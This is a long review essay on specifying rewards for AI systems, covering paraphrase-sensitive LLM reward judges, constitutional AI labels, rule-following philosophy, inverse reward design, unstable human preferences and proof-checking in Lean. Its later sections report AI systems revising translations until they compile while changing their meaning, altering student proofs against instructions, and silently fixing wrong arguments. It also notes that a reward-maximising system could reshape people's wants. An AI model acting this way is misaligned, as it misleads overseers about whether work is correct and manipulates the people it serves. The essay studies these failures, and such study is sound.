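If a reward depends on what an instruction means, rewording the instruction shouldn't change the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a recording. It pairs each of 2,390 recordings with about nine rewordings of its instruction, so only the wording varies. One model gave the same recording a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

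The table shows how often the same recording received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording of the instruction and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action restated as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
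| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

These figures overstate the effect of any single rewording, because nine wordings give a model many chances to give inconsistent verdicts. In the last column, an individual rewording reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict about 10% of the time. The rewordings seem to preserve the original meaning. In a sample of 210 candidates, people found 25 that changed it, and the researchers' filter had caught 24 of those.

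Inconsistent models also made worse choices. When picking the best of 20 recordings, Flash-Lite chose ones with an average true score of 3.22, hardly better than the 3.16 for random picks, while Sonnet's picks averaged 3.98. The two models' scores were equally far from the true scores on average, so average accuracy doesn't explain the difference. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained to score robots, was the most consistent of the four, which suggests that the right training can fix much of the problem.

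Rewording also affects trained agents. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested language models that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. A model trained on the original instructions succeeded 95.8% of the time on those and 61.8% on paraphrases. A larger model without this training fell from 82.1% to 60.1%, so the trained model's lead shrank from 13.7 percentage points to 1.7.

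In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes penalties for unsafe behaviour. Deleting the line "you are an expert Python coder" from its prompt made very little difference. That is reassuring, but the line contains no information about the task.

None of these experiments compares the reward code a model writes for two wordings of one task. Such a comparison would need many samples, because results vary a lot even with identical wording. In Wang and colleagues' study, ten reward functions written from the same DoorKey-8×8 prompt gave success rates with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. Retraining ten times with one of those functions gave a standard deviation of 0.3.

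### From a written principle to a reward

Companies that train chatbots also use sentences as specifications. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases. In the first, a model criticises its own answers using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites them, and developers train a new model on the rewrites. In the second, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which one in each pair better follows a randomly chosen principle. These decisions become the labels for reinforcement learning.

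Suppose the principle is to prefer the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and a user asks how gene editing works. Answer A explains it, and answer B politely declines. A judge that interprets "risky" narrowly will pick A, and one that interprets it broadly may pick B, but the label records only which answer the judge picked.

A reward model then learns scores $r$ that predict the labels. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it typically uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

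$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 60% of the labels for pairs like this favour A, the best-fitting gap is $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If 95% favour A, the gap is about 2.94. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores. A gap of 0.41 could mean that the judges found the answers almost equally good or that they disagreed about what "risky" means, and nobody can tell which from the score.

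To see how much interpretations differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They asked five open models whether the answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

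Unanimity is a demanding standard. If five judges choose between two verdicts and each independently departs from a common interpretation 15% of the time, they will fail to be unanimous in 56% of cases. But five judges tossing coins would fail in 94% of cases, so a failure rate of 85% is close to what we would expect if the judges shared no interpretation.

He and colleagues then tried a remedy from law. Courts interpret rules using canons of construction, such as reading a text narrowly or according to its purpose. Giving all five models the same canon usually reduced disagreement, although only a few of the twelve canons helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. But more agreement doesn't make an interpretation correct, and a canon is another rule that the models have to interpret.

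### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a teacher who has taught a pupil to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises the central passage, if following a rule only meant interpreting it, any behaviour could fit the rule under some interpretation.

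The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 plus 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

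The answer should then be 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past behaviour doesn't show which one you meant. If you reply that "plus" means counting two piles together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. If you say that you were always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic asks what makes that disposition correct.

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that correctness depends on a community. No fact about a person in isolation determines whether they mean addition. Other people will correct someone who answers 5, and we say that a person means addition if others generally accept their answers.

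Many philosophers think that Wittgenstein was instead rejecting the assumption that produces the regress. He says in the same passage that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this grasp in what we do. A walker who has learned to use signposts just goes where the signpost points, and needs an interpretation only when something is unclear, such as when the post has fallen over. On this view, training and custom come before interpretation, so there is no infinite chain of rules.

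Reward functions can resemble quus. For example, a rule that a running robot's trunk must stay above a certain height may fit every gait tested so far but also allow a strange one that nobody would call running. Everyone involved knows that the strange gait is wrong, so an engineer can deal with this problem without answering the sceptic. The hard part is identifying the gait before the search produces it.

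Language models can also behave in a quus-like way. Barman and colleagues found that models were almost perfect at adding numbers of the length they had trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. People also make more mistakes as sums get longer, but the increase is gradual, and they can usually recognise a mistake when someone points it out.

### Where the standard comes from

On one view, the meaning of a prompt depends on how the model was trained, so the training now contains the standard for success. The designer writes "stand upright", but the model's training determines what counts toward success and how much. Another model could apply a different standard to the same prompt, and the designer may never find out.

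On the second view, the model's training gives the prompt its meaning. People also learn words through training, but we don't conclude from this that the standard for "upright" is hidden in each person's brain. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that models trained on human text encode human preferences and values, which provides "a natural foundation" for generating rewards that match human intent.

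Critics reply that learning from a practice is different from taking part in one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask for reasons. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark is only a fixed record of past judgments. But designers sometimes correct models. Yu and colleagues taught their four-legged robot to moonwalk with four successive instructions, each responding to what the robot had just done. This is a small practice of correction, though it ends when the designer stops watching.

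An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers could give the same instruction to people and to models from several companies, and have each rank the same recordings of robots, including some with very odd gaits. If the models' rankings of the odd gaits match people's, and the rankings don't change when the instruction is reworded in ways people consider equivalent, the models have probably learned the shared use of the words. If each model's rankings are consistent but differ from the other models' where people agree, the standard depends on the particular model's training. If the models' rankings match each other but not people's, that would suggest the models all learned the same wrong standard from similar training.

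The experiments so far give some support to both views. General-purpose models often reverse their verdicts on a robot when the wording changes in ways that people consider trivial, which counts against the second view. The disagreement over "humanity's benefit" is weaker evidence, because people would probably disagree about that too. Wang and colleagues' three models had success rates on KeyCorridor ranging from 52% to 84% in one pass with the same prompt. This looks like a difference in skill, since all three had a clear description of the goal.

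The second view is more convincing for words with an established use. If a model gives a robot credit for standing upright while the robot is lying on the floor, any English speaker can point out the mistake. But the ordinary use of the words in the prompt doesn't determine whether a robot should be penalized twelve times as much for being level as for being low, or how much recovery justifies a harsher drug. When a model picks those numbers, the first view is right unless the designer checks them.

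## Inferring what the designer meant

A designer who can't check every number in a reward function can have the robot treat those numbers as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as orders. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that people write a reward with particular situations in mind, so it provides some information about what they want in those situations but may provide none about others. The robot infers the aims that could have led someone to write that reward.

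### From a written reward to the aim behind it

Suppose the reward for a run $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features such as squares of grass crossed. The designer's true weights are $w^*$, the weights she writes down are $\tilde w$, and she has a training environment $\tilde M$ in mind. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The main assumption is that she is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour in training is good by her own standard:

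$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}.$$

$Z(w^*)$ adds up the same expression for every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. At 0 she writes rewards at random, and at very high values she never makes a mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is how likely each possible aim is once the robot has the written reward:

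$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(w^*)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}.$$

The written weights enter this formula only through $\tilde\phi$, the behaviour they produce in training, so two written rewards that lead to the same training behaviour are equally good evidence for any given aim.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. It later encounters lava, which its designer never thought about. To add numbers to the example, suppose the training map has two routes, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. Each dirt square has a penalty of 1. The designer can set the penalty for each grass square to 3, which sends the robot over the dirt, or to 1, which sends it over the grass. She chooses 3. Her code doesn't mention lava, so lava has no penalty.

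Before seeing her code, the robot considers both grass penalties equally likely to be what she really wants. It gives an 80% chance that she wouldn't mind lava and a 20% chance that a lava square is as bad as 10 squares of dirt. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

| Real grass penalty | Real lava penalty | Prior | Chance that she writes 3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
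| 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

If her real grass penalty is 3, the dirt route is worth −4 to her and the grass route −6, so the chance that she writes 3 is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or 0.88. After we see her code, the probability that her real grass penalty is 3 rises from 50% to 88%. The probability that lava is bad stays at 20%, because neither training route crosses lava, so her choice fits every lava penalty equally well.

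Now the robot faces a new map with a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over six squares of dirt. Taken literally, the code gives the shortcut −2 and the detour −6, so the robot drives into the lava. Averaged over the posterior, the shortcut is worth −4 (−2 with probability 0.8 and −12 with probability 0.2), which still beats the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, which is −12 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, so it takes the detour. This caution comes from the posterior and the planning rule together. It applies to anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid a strange square that turned out to be a pot of gold.

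In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robots received 50 raw measurements per square and had no lava detector. Avoiding lava was harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Nobody tested the method on rewards that real designers had written.

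Whoever sets up the method must get three things right. The features must be able to express the real aim. If the robot describes terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them means "avoid lava". The prior must give the real aim some probability, since a robot that assigns zero probability to lava being harmful will never plan for that possibility. And the formula for the designer's mistakes must be roughly right. It treats them as random slips, but many of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of forgetting that rewards add up over time.

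More evidence can reduce the dependence on the prior. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them. If our designer also saw the second map and wrote a reward that avoided the shortcut, the probability that she minds lava would rise from 20% to about 93%. But this calculation assumes that her mistakes on different maps are independent, and a blind spot would affect her rewards on every map.

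In Eureka, GPT-4 writes the rewards and the metric $F$ determines which one is selected, so a winning reward is mainly evidence about $F$. Inferring what the human meant would require starting from something a human wrote, such as $F$ itself. Whoever wrote the kettle metric, which measures the position of the spout, may have been picturing robots that pour once the spout is over the bucket. For those robots, the spout metric would agree with one that measures the water in the bucket, so choosing the spout metric is little evidence that the designer didn't want water in the bucket.

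### One behaviour, three explanations

All this assumes that people tend to write rewards that serve their aims. Changing $\beta$ from 1 to −1 would describe a designer who tends to write rewards that defeat her aims. The written penalty of 3 would then make it 88% likely that she wanted a penalty of 1. It seems the robot should be able to learn which kind of designer she is by watching her long enough.

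Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Take someone who always picks a stable gait over a faster one:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Result |
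|---|---|---|
| Stable gait worth 1, fast gait worth 0 | Takes the option worth most | Stable gait |
| Stable gait worth −1, fast gait worth 0 | Takes the option worth least | Stable gait |
| Both worth 0 | Takes the stable gait regardless | Stable gait |

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour, there is a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does, and the other two rows follow from it.

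When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Each row of the table adds only a few lines of code to that description, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

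They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could make the sensible explanation very short, but someone would have to know that explanation already to design the language.

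Examining the algorithm inside a person's head might help show what they want. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. Her algorithm would show which is true, if we could tell which part of it represents the cards and which represents Bob.

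People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. As with Kripke's quus, hardly anyone would take the odd rows seriously, but it is hard to write down the assumptions that exclude them.

### What extra assumptions and data can settle

Recent work has clarified which assumptions are enough. Economists who study repeated choices have the same problem, since one pattern of choices fits many combinations of wants, beliefs and patience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where researchers can safely assume what people want. For example, a player serving in a game wants to win it, so their choice of serves can reveal their beliefs. Researchers can also change the environment and see how behaviour changes.

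If we instead assume we know how a person plans, their behaviour still leaves some ambiguity about the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if we know that someone chooses almost optimally and how they discount the future, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. The same freedom lets designers add certain extra rewards without changing the best policy. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, but rewards that are equivalent there can lead to different behaviour in a new one, such as the environment where the robot encountered lava.

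In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) compare watching people with experimenting on them. A user keeps choosing between two slot machines, and an observer sees only the choices. If the machines pay out 60% and 40% of the time but the user overlooks one win in five, the user experiences rates of 48% and 32%. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machines really pay out at those rates. However long the observer watches, they can't do better than guess which of the two users they are seeing.

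An experiment can detect a different bias, in which users discount losses from a machine they already trust. The observer makes the trusted machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps playing. If the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of forced losses can tell the two apart with as low an error rate as the observer wants. The test can't identify the user who overlooks wins, because that user sees a forced loss just as an unbiased one does. The observer must also know in advance how users learn and what form the bias takes. The theorem is therefore consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, because the data help only under those assumptions.

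Comparisons between pairs, which REvolve uses for robots and most companies use for chatbots, can make a large difference in quality look small if raters mostly miss it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds that a rater picks one option as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how much better the option really is, $\beta$ is now how well the rater notices the difference, and $\eta$ is the effect of any habit, such as favouring the first option. With no such habit, a difference of 0.2 that raters notice fully and a difference of 2 that they mostly miss ($\beta = 0.1$) both produce a 55–45 split. Collecting more votes would measure that split more precisely but wouldn't show which difference produced it.

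Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but voters easily notice C's faults only when comparing it with B. Out of 100 votes on each pair, A beats B 55 times, A beats C 55 times, and B beats C 73 times. A has 110 wins and B has 118. When each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first.

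Other measurements, such as response time, can recover some of the information that a single vote leaves out. In data on simple visual comparisons, Xing found that how long people took to answer indicated the size of the difference. A designer could time raters as they compare gaits, although a slow answer about a robot might have more causes than a slow answer about a picture.

### Criteria that change during grading

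Most of these methods assume that the designer has a definite aim. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for example, the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people may be less sure of their aims than these methods assume.

Researchers watched nine professional developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's output and writes automatic checks for them. The developers marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which a model picks out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

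Marking the outputs changed the criteria the developers were using to mark them, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another developer noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said.

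Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because they depended on what the model happened to produce. That is hard to judge from sessions of about an hour. The developers also had no stake in the tweets, and people building their own product might start with firmer aims.

Some revisions may just lower the standard. The developers who changed "all" to "most" did so after seeing that the outputs often fell short. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes similar revisions by 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who had to turn vague concepts, such as a patient's "healthcare need", into something a model could predict from existing data. If a model couldn't predict their first choice well, they might swap it for another outcome or combine several. This sometimes led to inventive solutions, but an outcome that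 is easier to predict isn't necessarily closer to what the patient needs.

### Preferences made during the choice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reviews psychologists' research on unstable preferences since the 1960s and applies it to the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, as if they had no opinion to report. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose A over B but rate B higher. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind.

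Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in two sets of ratings. In one, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When the researchers considered two requests equivalent, the same person's ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

These numbers are better evidence of inconsistency than of its cause. The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings into types and attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. But they based these judgments heavily on topic, assuming, for example, that nobody could have a view on a greeting. Carelessness would produce much the same ratings, though the researchers reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

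In a more controlled test, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers each rate two sets of seven research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a human, was in both sets. Each researcher's two ratings of it agreed only moderately (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the confidence interval included zero. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly.

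Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted a language model to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, a smaller increase than the unchanged idea had gained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fitting a system to one round of ratings produces only temporary gains. Another explanation fits the data equally well: the ratings were noisy, and the fitted model never chose noticeably better ideas.

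### Correcting an aim or creating one

On one reading of these results, people have a fairly stable aim but describe it badly at first. Seeing examples helps them correct the description, much as scientists correct a thermometer in epistemic iteration. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this reading, since the researchers in their study seem to have applied steady priorities with a lot of noise. However, the weights are averages over the whole group, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

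On the other reading, the examples help to create the aim. Before the developer saw "#Nike" and "Nike" side by side, there may have been no fact about which was right. Preference reversals strongly support this reading, because the answer changes with the method of asking and neither method is obviously the correct one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows a similar effect in experiments where training people or rewording the question brings their choices closer to the formula that an algorithm assumes. The paper takes the first reading and describes this as a change in how people express an underlying judgment, but the judgment itself could have changed and produced the same data.

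Some developers went back and changed earlier marks, which suggests that they saw those marks as mistakes. But they might instead have just formed a new aim and wanted their marks to be consistent with it. One developer gave two outputs bad marks for consistency, without believing the outputs were bad.

A better test would show people the same outputs in different random orders. Their criteria should become more alike as they see more outputs if they are discovering a stable aim, but people who saw different outputs first may still disagree at the end if the outputs create the aim. None of these studies ran this test, and the answer may differ between tasks such as getting water into a bucket and choosing between two gaits.

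If examples do create part of the designer's aim, inverse reward design still narrows the posterior with each new statement she makes, but the answer it reaches depends on which examples she saw. The system may also choose those examples. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formal version of this worry, a system that maximises a person's expected reward can gain by turning the person into someone with easily satisfied wants, even if it assigns a low probability to the person having had those wants all along.

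### When several people are the designer

Inverse reward design infers a single set of true weights. Suppose two designers share the lava robot, and one writes a grass penalty of 3 while the other writes 1. Each aim now has a likelihood of $0.88 \times 0.12$, so the posterior is 50–50, as it was before either designer wrote anything. Ten more statements from each wouldn't change it. The formula treats their disagreement as uncertainty about a single aim, although each designer may be quite sure of their own aim.

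Planning for the worst case then settles the dispute in favor of the designer who minds grass more, although nobody decided that it should. On the training map, the dirt route has a penalty of 4 under either aim and the grass route has a penalty of 2 or 6, so the robot takes the dirt route. This might be reasonable if the grass is somebody's garden, but it would let any one person veto a route by writing a large enough penalty.

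Some disagreements are about what words mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each rater may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. In Shankar and colleagues' study, two developers had the same rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to omit "#Nike" and the other wanted it to return "Nike". Both got the same automatic check, which matched what only one of them wanted. Clearer instructions can resolve disagreements like these, but not a disagreement about how much a robot's speed is worth to the people it cuts off.

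*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates what a system should do about disagreement from whose views it should count. A chatbot asked about car-free streets could present the main positions, argue from one the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population do. A robot in a crowd has fewer options because it has to take one route. It can follow a setting someone chooses, but its operators may choose a different setting than the pedestrians would.

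Averages can also hide which groups a system fails. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%.

Even cleaning the data can change whose views count. Among the people who rated harmful requests, the more consistent half rated them about 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent raters would partly mean removing lenient ones.

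## Checks that do not depend on the evaluator

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, many verdicts changed, but nothing outside the ratings could show whether the new verdicts were better. Using a stronger judge doesn't solve this, because someone has to check that judge too, even if researchers call its scores "gold". The checking can end only with something other than an evaluator's opinion, which might be a mathematical proof or a measurement of what happened in the world.

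### Six levels of checking

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts checks on language models by where their standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. For example, if a model solves $x^2 = 2x$ and answers only $x = 2$, its answer is correct but incomplete, because $x = 0$ is also a solution.

| Level | What the check relies on | Applied to the equation | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
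| L0 | A language model's word | The model reports that it checked its answer | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | A program confirms that the answer is a number | The answer fits the rules |
| L2 | An objective source, such as a known answer or a measurement | Putting 2 into the equation gives 4 = 4 | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | A system that can decide the whole question | A solver finds both solutions and shows that 0 is missing | The answer is correct and complete |
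| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The system covers every equation of this kind | The same, for every question in the domain |
| L5 | A universal checker | None exists | The same, for any question at all |

L5 is impossible partly because of Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. Many questions also have no formal answer.

Yin argues that a chain of checks can end at the core of a proof checker, a definition, or a conventional standard such as a unit of measurement, but not at a second language model. Yin puts the second model's verdict at L0 because the model, though external to the first, goes wrong in the same way and so doesn't count as independent. This is a sensible default, but it treats independence as all or nothing, even though researchers can measure how many mistakes two models share.

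A high level doesn't make a check accurate. In Yin's own experiment, a system with built-in mathematical checks solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems in each of three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20. The system's results depended mostly on how the model split up each problem, and a bad split gave the checker the wrong thing to check.

A high level also doesn't mean that the check tests the right property, as Yin accepts. For Eureka's kettle task, a solver could in principle find every arm position that puts the spout within 0.05 units of the bucket. That would be an L3 check of the metric, but it wouldn't show whether water leaves the kettle.

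Even assigning the levels takes judgment. Language models that classified checking methods without seeing Yin's answers agreed with Yin only moderately (0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and no independent human rater has attempted the classification.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a formal statement of a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. If the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound, a model in training can't earn reward for "proving" a false statement, however long it searches.

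But it can earn reward for proving the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function $f$ on a compact set $K$ (such as an interval with its endpoints) reaches a maximum. Here are three attempts to state it formally:

- If $K$ is not empty, there is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$. This is faithful.
- There is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$. This is false when $K$ is empty.
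- If $K$ is not empty, then for every $y$ in $K$ there is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$. This is trivially true, because $x$ can be $y$ itself.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Anyone who tries to prove the version without "not empty" will fail, and may then notice the mistake. The version with the reversed order has a one-line proof but is unrelated to maxima. So proof checking tends to expose mistranslations that make a theorem false, but not those that make it too easy. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements from a leading system differed in meaning from the originals.

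Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, ran a larger test with 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 87.2% of the statements into valid Lean, but only 57.7% of the statements had valid translations that both of the language models grading them accepted as faithful. Three people then reviewed each of the 67 valid translations that at least one model had rejected, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong, or about 27% of all the agent's valid translations.

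According to one textbook statement, a non-empty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of any member. Lean's mathematics library gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in the agent's Lean translation without containing the identity. This is easy to miss, and the three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

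Much of the problem came from letting the agent revise its work until it was valid Lean, which is only a proxy for a faithful translation. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 24% of the statements, and the judges accepted its translations of 20%. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, those figures rose to 89% and 56%, but the number of translations that were valid Lean and rejected by the judges also rose, from 9 to 76.

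The same kind of revision can hide the mistakes a check is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Some incorrect steps would compile only if the error was fixed, so the system fixed it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

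Newer models translate much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for about 95% of the textbook statements in one attempt, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% from each. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had current models do two more reviews of the 54 rejected translations, and only 4 turned out to be wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody rechecked the accepted translations and Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers. Still, most of the rejections seem to have come from the judge's mistakes or flawed textbook statements.

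This will happen to any fixed judge as the system it grades improves. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $f$ the share of good outputs that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of rejections that are deserved is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

If a judge rejects 10% of good outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the outputs are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% of the outputs are wrong. At that point, further training on the judge's verdicts would mostly teach the system to avoid good outputs that the judge rejects.

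Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof, although the written argument was still wrong.

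Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". The Lean version establishes the theorem. But one estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and so is weaker. They conclude only that the Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is right, and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and the newer models' performance on textbook statements suggests that ordinary cases are much easier.

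Proof checking still greatly reduces what people have to read. To trust a theorem, they need to understand its formal statement and the definitions it uses, but they can skip a proof of more than a hundred pages. A proof about a robot would offer the same advantage. It could show that an arm never presses harder than a given limit if the arm obeys certain equations. Engineers would still have to test whether the real arm obeys them, and someone would have to choose the limit.

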